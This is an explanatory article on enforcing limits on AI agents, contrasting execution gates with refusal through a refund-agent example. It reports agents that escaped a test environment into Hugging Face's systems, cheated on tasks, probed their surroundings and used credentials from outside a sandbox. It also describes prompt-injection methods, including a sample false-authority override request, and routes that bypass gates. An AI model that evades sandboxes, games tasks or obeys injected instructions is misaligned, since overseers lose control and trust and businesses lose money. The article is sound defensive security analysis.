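# Execution gates for AI agents: structural enforcement compared with refusal

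## Background: how an agent's output becomes an action

An execution gate is a check that an AI agent's proposed action must pass before it can take effect. An agent here means a language model and the software that lets it use tools in a loop, for example to query a database or edit files. An effect is any change the agent makes outside itself, such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent message.

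Developers can limit an agent's effects in two ways. Under refusal-based control, the agent can already cause the effect, and safety depends on the model or a later component declining to do so. Under structural enforcement, the system is built so that every path to the effect runs through an execution gate that the agent can neither skip nor alter, so prevention does not depend on what the model outputs. Under either approach, an agent that should not pay out $5,000 normally does not, but the results can differ when the model writes something nobody wanted. This section shows why by following a single action from the model's text to the money leaving an account.

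### One refund, step by step

An online shop might use a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through a payments service. The agent may refund up to $100 without approval, but anything larger needs an employee's consent. For now, that rule exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions. Real deployments are similar. The main example in the Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* is a retailer's customer service agent that could issue refunds above its limit or look up one customer's data while serving another.

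Suppose a customer writes that a $40 mug arrived broken.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a block of text containing the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email.
2. The model writes a reply. Part of the reply is a tool call, meaning structured text that names a tool and its arguments: the refund tool, order 4417, $40.
3. The harness parses the reply, finds the tool call and matches the tool's name to a piece of code.
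4. That code sends a request to the payments service and attaches the shop's secret key, which shows the service that the request comes from the shop.
5. The payments service checks the key and returns $40 to the customer's card. This is the effect.
6. The service's confirmation goes back to the harness, which adds it to the text and calls the model again. The model may now write another tool call, perhaps an email to the customer, or a final answer that ends the loop.

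The model takes part only in step 2. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In Anthropic's version, the application repeats the cycle as long as the model's replies give "tool use" as the reason for stopping, and exits the loop for any other reason. OpenAI's *function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps, and the application again runs the code.

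What a model can do depends on the software and credentials around it. For example, a reply that asks for a $5,000 refund is only text on a screen in a chat window, produces an error message in a harness with no refund tool, and moves $5,000 out of the account in the shop's current harness. The model's output is identical in all three cases. A text-only model can still cause harm, because the purpose of a harness is to turn text into action without a person in between.

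It also matters whose computer runs the tool. The developer's application runs most tools, but Anthropic runs some on its own servers, including web search and code execution. Those operations have usually finished by the time the application receives the reply, so a check inside the application comes too late to stop them. A shell tool lets a model request any command the machine will accept in a single call, so even an agent with few tools may be able to take many different actions.

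### The harness and its credentials

The word "harness" has no settled definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports only some recurring features, chiefly that the model supplies the reasoning while the harness supplies the tools and constraints. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven systems, most of them coding agents, and counts everything except the model as harness. It divides the harness into seven subsystems, one of which determines which actions run, which need a user's approval and which are forbidden.

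That subsystem varies widely between harnesses. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of roughly 100 lines, it consists of limits on cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox (a confined environment for running programs) on three operating systems. Knowing which model an agent uses therefore reveals little about what would stop it. Barbaste and colleagues also compared eight of the harnesses with their versions from a quarter earlier, and found that rules about behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration.

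A credential is a secret or signed token that a service accepts as proof that the sender may do something. The payments service in the example receives a request with a key attached, but no information about the agent, the email or the shop's $100 rule. If the key allows refunds of any size, the service will process a $5,000 refund the same way as a $40 one.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, describe the same gap with email. A user allows an agent to send one specific summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and still lets through a message to someone else, because it never received the limits on recipient and content. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish tool availability (what an agent can invoke) from authorization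 (what it may do). The shop has given its agent a refund tool and a key, but no software yet connects them to its rule about $100.

The credential's location matters as well as its scope. In the six steps above, the key stays in the harness's code and never enters the model's text. If the agent could obtain the key, for example by reading the file that holds it, it could call the payments service directly and bypass any check inside the refund tool.

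### The Model Context Protocol

Many harnesses now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and services. MCP's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its 28 July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the standard's three roles. The host is the application that runs the model; in the shop's case, this is the harness. A server offers tools. A client is a connector inside the host that links it to exactly one server. The client mainly sends the server two kinds of request, one for its list of tools and one to run a tool with given arguments. If the shop moved its refund tool to an MCP server, the harness would fetch the tool's description, pass it to the model and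 forward the model's call. The code in step 4 would then run in the server.

MCP has security rules but leaves their enforcement to whoever builds the host and the server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must validate inputs and control access, and there should always be a human who can deny a call. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Microsoft wrote in an April 2026 post that the protocol has no built-in step for evaluating a policy before a call runs. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, because it was introducing a toolkit to add that step, but the protocol's own text supports the claim.

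In the July 2026 version, requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can check it without opening the body of the message. The gateway could use this to block the refund tool altogether. But it couldn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $5,000 one without reading the body, unless the server's developer had marked the amount to be copied into a header too.

Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025) addresses a version of the stray-key problem by forbidding "token passthrough", in which a server accepts tokens without checking that they were issued for it and passes them on to the service behind it. A client with a token that works directly at that service can bypass the server's rate limits, validation and monitoring.

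### Prompt injection

The model reads everything as one stream of text, including the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email and the result of the last tool call. AWS notes that language models do not robustly separate commands from data. Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text in the agent's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The support agent is exposed to it because anyone with an email address can send the model text.

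Attackers can also reach the model through less obvious channels than email. Microsoft points to the answers that tools return, which become input for the model's next step, and to tool descriptions, because anyone can host an MCP server and the text its owner writes goes straight to the model. Even without an attacker, a model can misread an order or invent an amount, and write a bad tool call as fluently as a correct one.

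AWS concludes that a designer should treat the model as an untrusted actor. This assumption is pessimistic, given that the model gets most refunds right, and AWS sells a product built on that assumption. It is still useful in design because an engineer who adopts it does not need to predict which emails will arrive or how a given model will react to them.

### Six places to stop an action

Between the shop's decision to deploy an agent and the movement of money there are six places where something can stop a refund.

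1. Before the harness offers the tool. MCP allows a server to vary its list of tools with the caller's authorization, and AWS's gateway leaves out any tool that its policies would always deny. A model can still write the name of a tool that it never saw, since it can write any text, so this works only if the system also rejects calls to tools off the list. And it cannot help with a tool the agent needs. The shop's agent must have the refund tool in order to pay back $40.

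2. In the model. Training or written instructions may lead the model to decline, in which case the harness receives no tool call to run. Much deployed software relies on this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5 of them rest on the model's own compliance with rules in its prompt.

3. In the harness. After parsing the call and before running it, ordinary code can compare the amount with 100, or hold the call until an employee approves it.

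4. In a separate process. A gateway between the harness and the tool can make the same comparison without relying on the harness to do it. AWS places its check here and denies every call that no policy permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample policy for a refund tool, with the stated requirement that one named user may refund $500 or less. The code beneath it admits only amounts under $500, so it would turn away a refund of exactly $500.

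5. In the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can deny a program access to files, other programs or the network, regardless of which tool call started the program.

6. At the receiving service. The payments service can reject the request itself, provided that it supports limits on a key and the shop has set one.

These places differ in what a check can observe. *ActPlane* (2026), which proposes enforcement in the operating system, points out that checks on tool calls cover only the requests that pass through the harness. A running tool may start other programs, which those checks cannot detect. A check in the operating system can detect them, but it works at the level of files and connections, and a connection to the payments service looks much the same whether it carries a request for $40 or $5,000.

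*guardscope* (2026) maps 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and eight arrangements of checks that people use in practice. A gateway in front of the harness receives tool requests with their full meaning. But the harness may also start tool servers as local programs, and code that the agent runs may open its own network connections. In both cases, an action can take effect without passing through the gateway. Even if the shop's check compares the amount with $100 correctly, it offers little assurance until someone has also established which routes lead to the payments service.

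For any agent, the main question is what prevents the effect if the model outputs the worst possible call. This sets aside how often the model writes such a call, which better training can change. The worst call need not be the largest, since a $90 refund to someone who never bought anything is within the shop's limit and still loses the money. In the simpler case of a request for $5,000, nothing in the shop's system prevents the payment once the model has written the call in step 2, because the shop's rule is a sentence in the prompt, the harness runs any call it can parse, and the key has no ceiling.

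## Refusal: the agent can act, and something later declines

Under refusal-based control, the shop leaves the agent's refund tool and unlimited key unchanged and relies on something declining to use them. That may be the model itself, a second model that checks its output, or someone who reviews refunds afterwards.

### The forms of refusal

AI companies train their models to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes how the company prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, lists trained refusals, classifiers and later detection as its protections against cyber abuse. A model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to decline, so the shop's agent can compare a customer's complaint with the order record. But it has only that text, so it cannot tell whether the sender owns the email address. If the model fails to decline, it writes a tool call, and the harness runs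 that call like any other.

Training cannot cover the shop's $100 rule, because the company that trained the model doesn't know about it. The shop therefore puts the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text. Such instructions do change models' behavior. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. In September it reported an improvement from the same kind of instructions for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the model receives the shop's rule as text, alongside the customer's email, and the rule works only if the model follows it.

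A guard model is a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of the main one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an "auto-review" mode in Codex, the company's coding agent. In this mode, a guard model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm.

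What a guard can catch depends on what its developer passes to it. A guard that reads only the proposed refund cannot tell that the customer never bought a mug, while one that also reads the email is exposed to any instructions an attacker has hidden there. If the guard raises no objection, the call runs. (A developer could also place the same model inside an execution gate, so that nothing runs without its approval.)

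Guards also block harmless work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says the new safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are true, around half of the earlier blocks added little protection.

The last form is detection after the act, when a person or program reviews the record of what the agent did. A reviewer can use information that nobody had beforehand, such as a run of refunds to the same card. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed millions of model runs and found that the models involved had increasingly cheated on tasks and probed their surroundings during training. A review can prevent a repeat, but the first effect has already happened. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken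 refund, but it cannot recall an email. Any harm that the review misses continues unnoticed.

### Where refusal works well

Refusal can stop actions that the shop's rules would allow. The shop's limit would let through the $90 refund to someone who never bought anything, but a model that has read the order history may notice that there is no order, even if nobody at the shop thought of the case. Similarly, the shop may have no rule about customers who ask the agent to confirm a neighbour's address, but a well-trained model will probably recognise the problem.

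Refusal also governs the text an agent writes. An agent with permission to send emails can use them to insult a customer, give dangerous advice about a faulty heater or promise a replacement that the shop doesn't stock. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue for structural enforcement more firmly than most, but they distinguish authorization security, which means that no forbidden action runs, from overall safety. They accept that their proposed architecture does not prevent a user with permission to send emails from sending harmful ones.

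Finally, trained refusal comes with the model and needs no policy from the shop, which matters for a small company that would otherwise have no protection. A gate requires someone to decide in advance what it should allow and to revise those decisions as the business changes.

### Prompts compared with a proxy

Refusal is weaker when the developer knows exactly which actions to forbid. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared forbidding tools in the prompt with removing them.

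Uppala assembled 507 tool descriptions in MCP format, modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. Each simulated agent had a role that permitted one domain. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks that called for a tool from a forbidden domain, 50 in each of four groups:

- requests that named the forbidden operation outright
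- requests that only implied it
- requests that claimed special authority, such as a supposed chief financial officer telling an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000
- requests that put a harmless step before the forbidden one

Each model attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, it received the tools of both domains (71 to 182 in total) with no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a system prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden domain's tools before the model received the list. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

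| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts. Llama chose a forbidden tool in 8 of the 200 tasks, Haiku in 23 and Qwen in 74. Failure rates also varied with the kind of request. Llama and Haiku never failed on the two-step tasks, but Haiku failed on 22% of the requests that claimed special authority, and Qwen failed on 58% of the implied requests. A developer could not have predicted this pattern from the models' general ability, which is one of Uppala's main points.

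For the first column, the models had not been told which tools were off limits, so a model that answered a refund request with the refund tool was doing as asked. When the prompt did prohibit those tools, models chose them in 4 to 37% of cases. The paper's abstract blurs the two conditions by saying that models chose forbidden tools in 48 to 68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to". *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeats that figure as the rate under "prompt-only control".

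Uppala's proxy is a separate program between the agent and its tools, and it checks the agent's role twice.

1. The agent asks for the list of tools and presents a signed token that states its role. The proxy verifies the signature, looks up which labels the role may use, and returns only the tools with those labels.
2. When the model writes a call, the proxy checks the named tool against the role again before forwarding the call. This catches a forbidden name that the model has invented or that an attacker has supplied.

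The first step took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. A language model typically takes at least half a second to reply.

The 0% in the last column follows from these two checks and would have been the same for any model and any number of tasks. This guarantee covers only the choice of tool. The proxy decides by label, so an agent with access to payments can refund $5,000 as easily as $40. The guarantee also depends on an honest token issuer and an accurate tool registry, and Uppala excludes cases in which one agent hands work to another with wider permissions.

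Lee and Lee, of the Korea Trade Network, tested agents that handled trade data under agreements requiring certain fields to stay hidden from the model. Withholding tools hardly helped. Protected data leaked in 54 of 219 adversarial trials when a filter withheld tools, and in 56 when the only protection was a prompt, probably because the filter did not change what the remaining tools returned. In a separate test, a check that removed the named fields from tool calls and their results kept them from the model in all 105 cases, while an instruction in the prompt failed in all 105. The instruction had little chance of working, because a model has already received a field by the time it can follow an instruction to ignore it.

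The middle column of Uppala's table also needs careful interpretation. Uppala forced every model to call a tool, so none could decline. A model that recognised a false claim of authority still had to choose between a forbidden tool that suited the request and a permitted one that did not. The models are also small. Two have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line. Nobody could repeat the test unchanged on Claude Fable 5.2, because it rejects requests that force a tool call, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes.

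Uppala ran a second test in which the models could decline, with 140 ordinary requests that the permitted tools could satisfy and 100 requests that they could not. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku called no tool for 99% of the unsatisfiable requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. But Haiku also completed only 19% of the ordinary requests correctly, compared with 61% for Qwen and 78% for Llama, so it may have been reluctant to call tools at all. Uppala does not describe the 100 requests as adversarial, so the 99% does not replace the 11.5% in the table.

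In the second test, with the forbidden tools withheld, Llama still called a tool in 71% of the unsatisfiable requests. The proxy limited Llama to permitted tools but did not stop it from calling one when none fitted the request.

### Why training cannot guarantee a refusal

No model in Uppala's main test reached zero with a prompt alone. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can never guarantee zero, at least against prompt injection. Their argument concerns the separation of commands from data. When the two are separated, a trusted component outside the model decides whether text is a command based on where it came from, before anything runs. Text classed as data can then never trigger an operation reserved for commands.

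Their Theorem 3.3 has two premises:

1. Trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.
2. The system decides which parts are commands only from the content of that stream and the model's own computation. No trusted component checks a label of origin that an attacker cannot forge.

According to the theorem, there is always some text an attacker could write that would, "with non-zero probability", make the model treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction. The same applies to any guard model that reads the same stream.

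The first premise is true of the shop's harness. The harness may mark where the shop's instructions end and the customer's email begins, but the markers are also tokens, and Bhattarai and Vu point out that an attacker can imitate them. A harness can be built to remove imitations from the email. The marker is then reliable, but the model's response to it still depends on training.

The second premise holds while the shop relies on the model and its guards, but not once ordinary code outside the model records where each piece of text came from and uses that record to decide what may run. Bhattarai and Vu recommend adding such code, along with a gate that checks every proposed action.

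They sketch a proof. A system that infers commands from content relies on a heuristic about text that the attacker partly controls. The attacker can therefore look for text that falls on the wrong side of the boundary, for example by imitating a system prompt or by using a program to search for an effective string of characters. They conclude that no learned boundary can be unforgeable, because the attacker and the classifier work with the same material.

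This sketch assumes much of its conclusion. Sharing a channel with an attacker does not by itself make forgery possible. A digital signature travels in the same message as the text it protects, but an attacker who can write any message still cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. A model that treated all text as data could not be fooled this way either, though it would be useless. Experience supports the theorem better, because researchers have repeatedly found inputs that cross learned boundaries. Bhattarai and Vu could reply that a signature check is the kind of exact, external test they want. That would be a fair defence of their advice, but the theorem would still rest on evidence about today's models instead of on logic alone.

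The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. A language model normally picks each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some chance. Almost any output therefore has a non-zero probability even when nobody is attacking, and a chance of one in a trillion would satisfy the theorem. Bhattarai and Vu say that they do not expect every deployment to fail and do not deny that defences help. They claim only that training cannot provide a guarantee, so the size of the risk has to be measured.

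### How much a small failure rate matters

Repeating an attack raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, even if each attempt rarely works. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Llama's 4% rate and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. Uppala's 95% confidence interval for that rate is 1.8% to 7.7%, so the chance over 50 attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. At a rate of 0.2%, it is still about 10%.

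Real attempts are not independent, and published tests show how far the formula can be off. They include:

- a test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan, which appears in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*
- figures for Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, that VentureBeat took from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results
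- results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which TechFeed gives, on a newer benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States
- *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which attacked agents through web content and let the attacker revise the injection after each failure

The last column of the table applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
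|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Sonnet 5, *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.7% after up to 64 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.2% after up to 64 | 27% |
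| Kimi K2, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.59% | 95.4% after up to 64 | 32% |

In the Opus rows, the formula overestimates the danger, and the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed early in others, so later attempts add few new successes. On *BrowseSafe++*, the formula errs in both directions. The original injections succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 than against any of the other six models, but an attacker who could revise them still succeeded on almost two thirds of the tasks. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will fare against an attacker who can keep adjusting.

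Some of those successes only changed the agent's answer. The attacks that changed something in the application are more like the shop's refund, and they succeeded less often: 8% of the time against Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5, and between 59% and 91% against the other five models.

Defences can look better than they are if researchers test them only on fixed attacks. For this reason, *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injections, limits its claims to such attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attacking program never found a successful attack to learn from. They left the result out because they did not consider a failed search evidence of robustness.

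In one of the best recent results, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so a determined attacker could succeed more often.

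The rate also depends on where the agent works, so the shop cannot simply adopt a published rate as its own. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but on a graphical interface the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. OpenAI reported a similar contrast for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026).

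Whether a failure rate of 1 or 2% is acceptable depends mostly on the worst loss a single failure could cause. If the payments service capped every refund at $100, the shop could absorb the loss from an occasional failure, but with a key that has no limit, one failure could empty the account.

### The hundredfold reduction

The strongest evidence for refusal is how quickly it has improved. Anthropic used a deliberately weakened sandbox to test its models on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely to say it suspected a test than other recent Claude models, except its sibling Fable 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder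 to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Lee and Lee cite a larger effect, reporting that OpenAI's production harness and system prompt can cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The figure comes from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first writes that the tendency "can drop over 100x" with the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. It later calls the experiments preliminary, names the Codex harness instead, and puts the remaining tendency at less than 1% of the baseline. The baseline is a model with the lightweight, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

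A drop that large is impressive and suggests that an agent with a bare research prompt is a poor guide to how a finished product behaves. But both passages give only a ratio. The evaluation behind the incident has 898 tasks. If, hypothetically, agents attacked outside infrastructure in half of them at baseline, a hundredfold cut would still leave four or five attacks each time OpenAI ran the full set. The comparison also changes the prompt and the harness together, so it cannot separate the effect of an instruction from that of a harness that may give the model fewer ways to act.

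OpenAI also ran its auto-review model on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Whether flagging them would have stopped the agents depends on which actions the model missed. OpenAI's plan does not depend on either result. Its first item is a more secure research environment with stronger isolation, and OpenAI warns in the report against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

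## Non-bypassability: when a gate is the only path to an effect

Execution gates and refusal can both stop an action, but they differ in what happens when nothing objects. Under refusal-based control, the shop's harness runs a $5,000 refund unless the model, a guard or an employee intervenes. A gate blocks the refund until it receives permission, so the money stays in the account if no answer comes.

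This holds only if the agent has no other way to cause the refund and cannot change the gate. Computer scientists worked out these conditions in the 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person at a shared computer.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer but did not protect against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run programs on it. An agent poses a similar problem, because the shop gives it access on purpose and a stranger's email may then steer it.

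The panel's proposed solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Because the check must always be invoked, Anderson concluded that any program that skips it becomes part of the security apparatus, and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If the shop let a nightly script issue refunds without going through the gate, that script would need as much scrutiny as the gate.

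Anderson used a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III, as an example of how a system can fail. A hardware register kept each program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended the register's check, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to verify, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

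Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the shop lowers its refund limit from $100 to $50 at noon, a gate that reuses its morning approval of an $80 refund will allow a refund that now exceeds the limit.

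Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to grant access only by explicit permission, so that anything nobody has considered stays forbidden. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. They argued that people are more likely to notice when a system wrongly refuses access than when it wrongly grants it. Suppose the shop lists the kinds of refund its agent may issue and forgets gift cards. A customer's refund fails, the customer complains and the shop corrects the list. If the shop instead lists the kinds its agent may not issue and forgets gift cards, the agent pays out on them and perhaps nobody notices.

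### Failing closed and failing open

A default decides the cases that no rule covers, but the check itself can also break. A system fails closed if it denies actions when the check is missing, broken or unreachable, and fails open if it allows them.

The same product can do both. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package of policy checks introduced in April 2026, denies an action if an error occurs while it evaluates a policy. But with no policies loaded, it allows every action by default, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. In Microsoft's example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets the policy files, and the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although no rule applies to it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of unnoticed failure. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies whatever the rules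 do not allow.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) argues that both individual requests and the system as a whole should fail closed. A request fails closed if the action is denied when the check is unreachable or returns an answer whose signature fails verification. The system fails closed if the agent won't start without a working check and stops taking consequential actions when it loses contact with it.

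Failing closed reduces availability. Dobrin and Chmiel accept that an attacker who overloads such a check causes an outage, though not a bypass. The shop can tolerate refunds arriving an hour late. But if an agent's job is to freeze stolen bank cards, a gate that fails closed blocks the freeze and lets the thief keep spending, so its designer has to decide which failure does less harm.

### A test for other paths

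A graph can make "no other path" exact, though the definition here is an illustration, not a standard from the literature. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first can cause something to happen at the second. A gate is non-bypassable for an effect if deleting the gate from the graph leaves no directed path from the agent to the effect.

Suppose the shop has now built a gate, a separate program that compares the amount with $100 before the refund tool runs and holds anything larger for an employee. The shop has also given the agent a shell for searching order logs, and the payments key is in a file that the shell can read. There are two paths to the money:

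```
agent → gate → refund tool → payments service → money
agent → shell (with the key) → payments service → money
```

Deleting the gate breaks the upper path but leaves the lower one intact. The gate is therefore bypassable, even if its checks on amounts have always been correct.

The shop can fix this by moving the key into a process whose files and memory the shell cannot read. That process attaches the key only to requests that the gate has approved. The shell can still contact the payments service, but the service rejects requests without a key. The shop should also cancel the old key and issue a new one, because copies may survive in a log or in the agent's earlier output. Once the shell cannot reach a usable key, deleting the gate leaves the agent unable to use the payments service.

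Instead of moving the key, the shop could remove the shell or block its network access. A system may also need several gates to cover different routes, and the test is then to delete them all together and check whether any path remains.

The deletion test does not detect tampering. If the agent can edit the file that contains the $100 limit, it can raise the limit to $10,000 while every path still runs through the gate. The shop therefore has to repeat the test with "someone changes the gate's code or settings" as the effect. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same regress in file permissions. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file, one must check O'Hara's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change them, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them.

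A drawing also goes out of date. Microsoft's limitations page describes an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during the next, which does not involve email. Each credential an agent collects may add an arrow that was absent when the agent started, and the toolkit does not track which ones it has collected. The test also cannot find a route that nobody drew. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that proving a system prevents all unauthorized use means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

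### Separating the path from the decision

Whether a gate is on the only path to the effect is a separate question from whether it decides by a fixed rule or by a learned judgement, such as a classifier's output. Discussions of gates often merge the two questions, but all four combinations of answers are possible, as these versions of the shop's system show.

| | Fixed rule | Learned judgement |
|---|---|---|
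| **Gate on the only path** | Only the gate can use the payments key, and it pays refunds of up to $100 | Only the gate can use the payments key, and it pays a refund if a fraud model approves |
| **Another path exists** | The harness compares each amount with $100, but the shell can also use the key | A guard model reviews each refund call, but the shell can also use the key |

Bhattarai and Vu advocate the top-left combination. Their theorem states that no sequence of model outputs can lead to an action that such a gate's authorization function denies. The theorem's conditions include complete mediation, a deterministic authorization function and no language model in the decision.

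Complete mediation is enough to stop a denied action from running, even if a language model issued the denial. The fixed rule adds protection against persuasion, because an attacker's text cannot change the result of a comparison with 100. If a fraud model replaces the rule, every refund still needs approval, but an attacker may be able to get the model to approve one.

A learned judgement also fits badly with Anderson's requirement that people can analyse and test the mechanism completely. Anderson thought an operating system of 200,000 instructions was too large for that, and a language model has billions of parameters whose combined behaviour nobody can check exhaustively. A fraud model on the only path can still be useful, because it might flag the $90 refund to someone who never bought anything, but the shop cannot rely on it for the same guarantee.

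The bottom-left combination is easy to mistake for a stronger one because its rule is exact. Dobrin and Chmiel make this point about Microsoft's toolkit, which Microsoft advertises as deterministic. Determinism describes how the toolkit decides once it receives a request, but doesn't guarantee that every action triggers one.

Products can mix the columns. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes configurable patterns alongside a classifier that looks for dangerous intentions however they are phrased. A check can also move between rows without changing how it decides. Dobrin and Chmiel propose moving the content checks from Galileo Agent Control, a framework that runs them inside the agent's process, to an enforcement point that the agent cannot bypass.

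### Hard cases

Galileo's framework is a checking library, which the agent's own code must call. A programmer marks a function, and the library checks the function's input or output. If the policy denies the action, the library raises an error inside the agent's process before the action proceeds. Dobrin and Chmiel object that the library does not check a function that nobody marked.

Whether a library passes the test depends on what else the agent can do. If fixed harness code calls the library before every tool, and the model can only choose among those tools, every path to the effect goes through the library. This holds only if the harness works correctly, so the harness is part of the trusted computing base, the set of components the guarantee depends on. But if one of the tools runs code with the harness's permissions, that code may reach the effect without calling the library, or change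 the library.

A gate can still be bypassed when the decision is made on another machine. Security engineers distinguish a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow an action, from a policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. Dobrin and Chmiel discuss the Authorization Fabric, a design from a Microsoft community blog in which a separate, protected service makes the decision. The agent's runtime still has to request the decision and act on it. According to the blog, builders should leave no route to a tool that avoids the authorization call, so the guarantee depends on how well each builder follows that advice.

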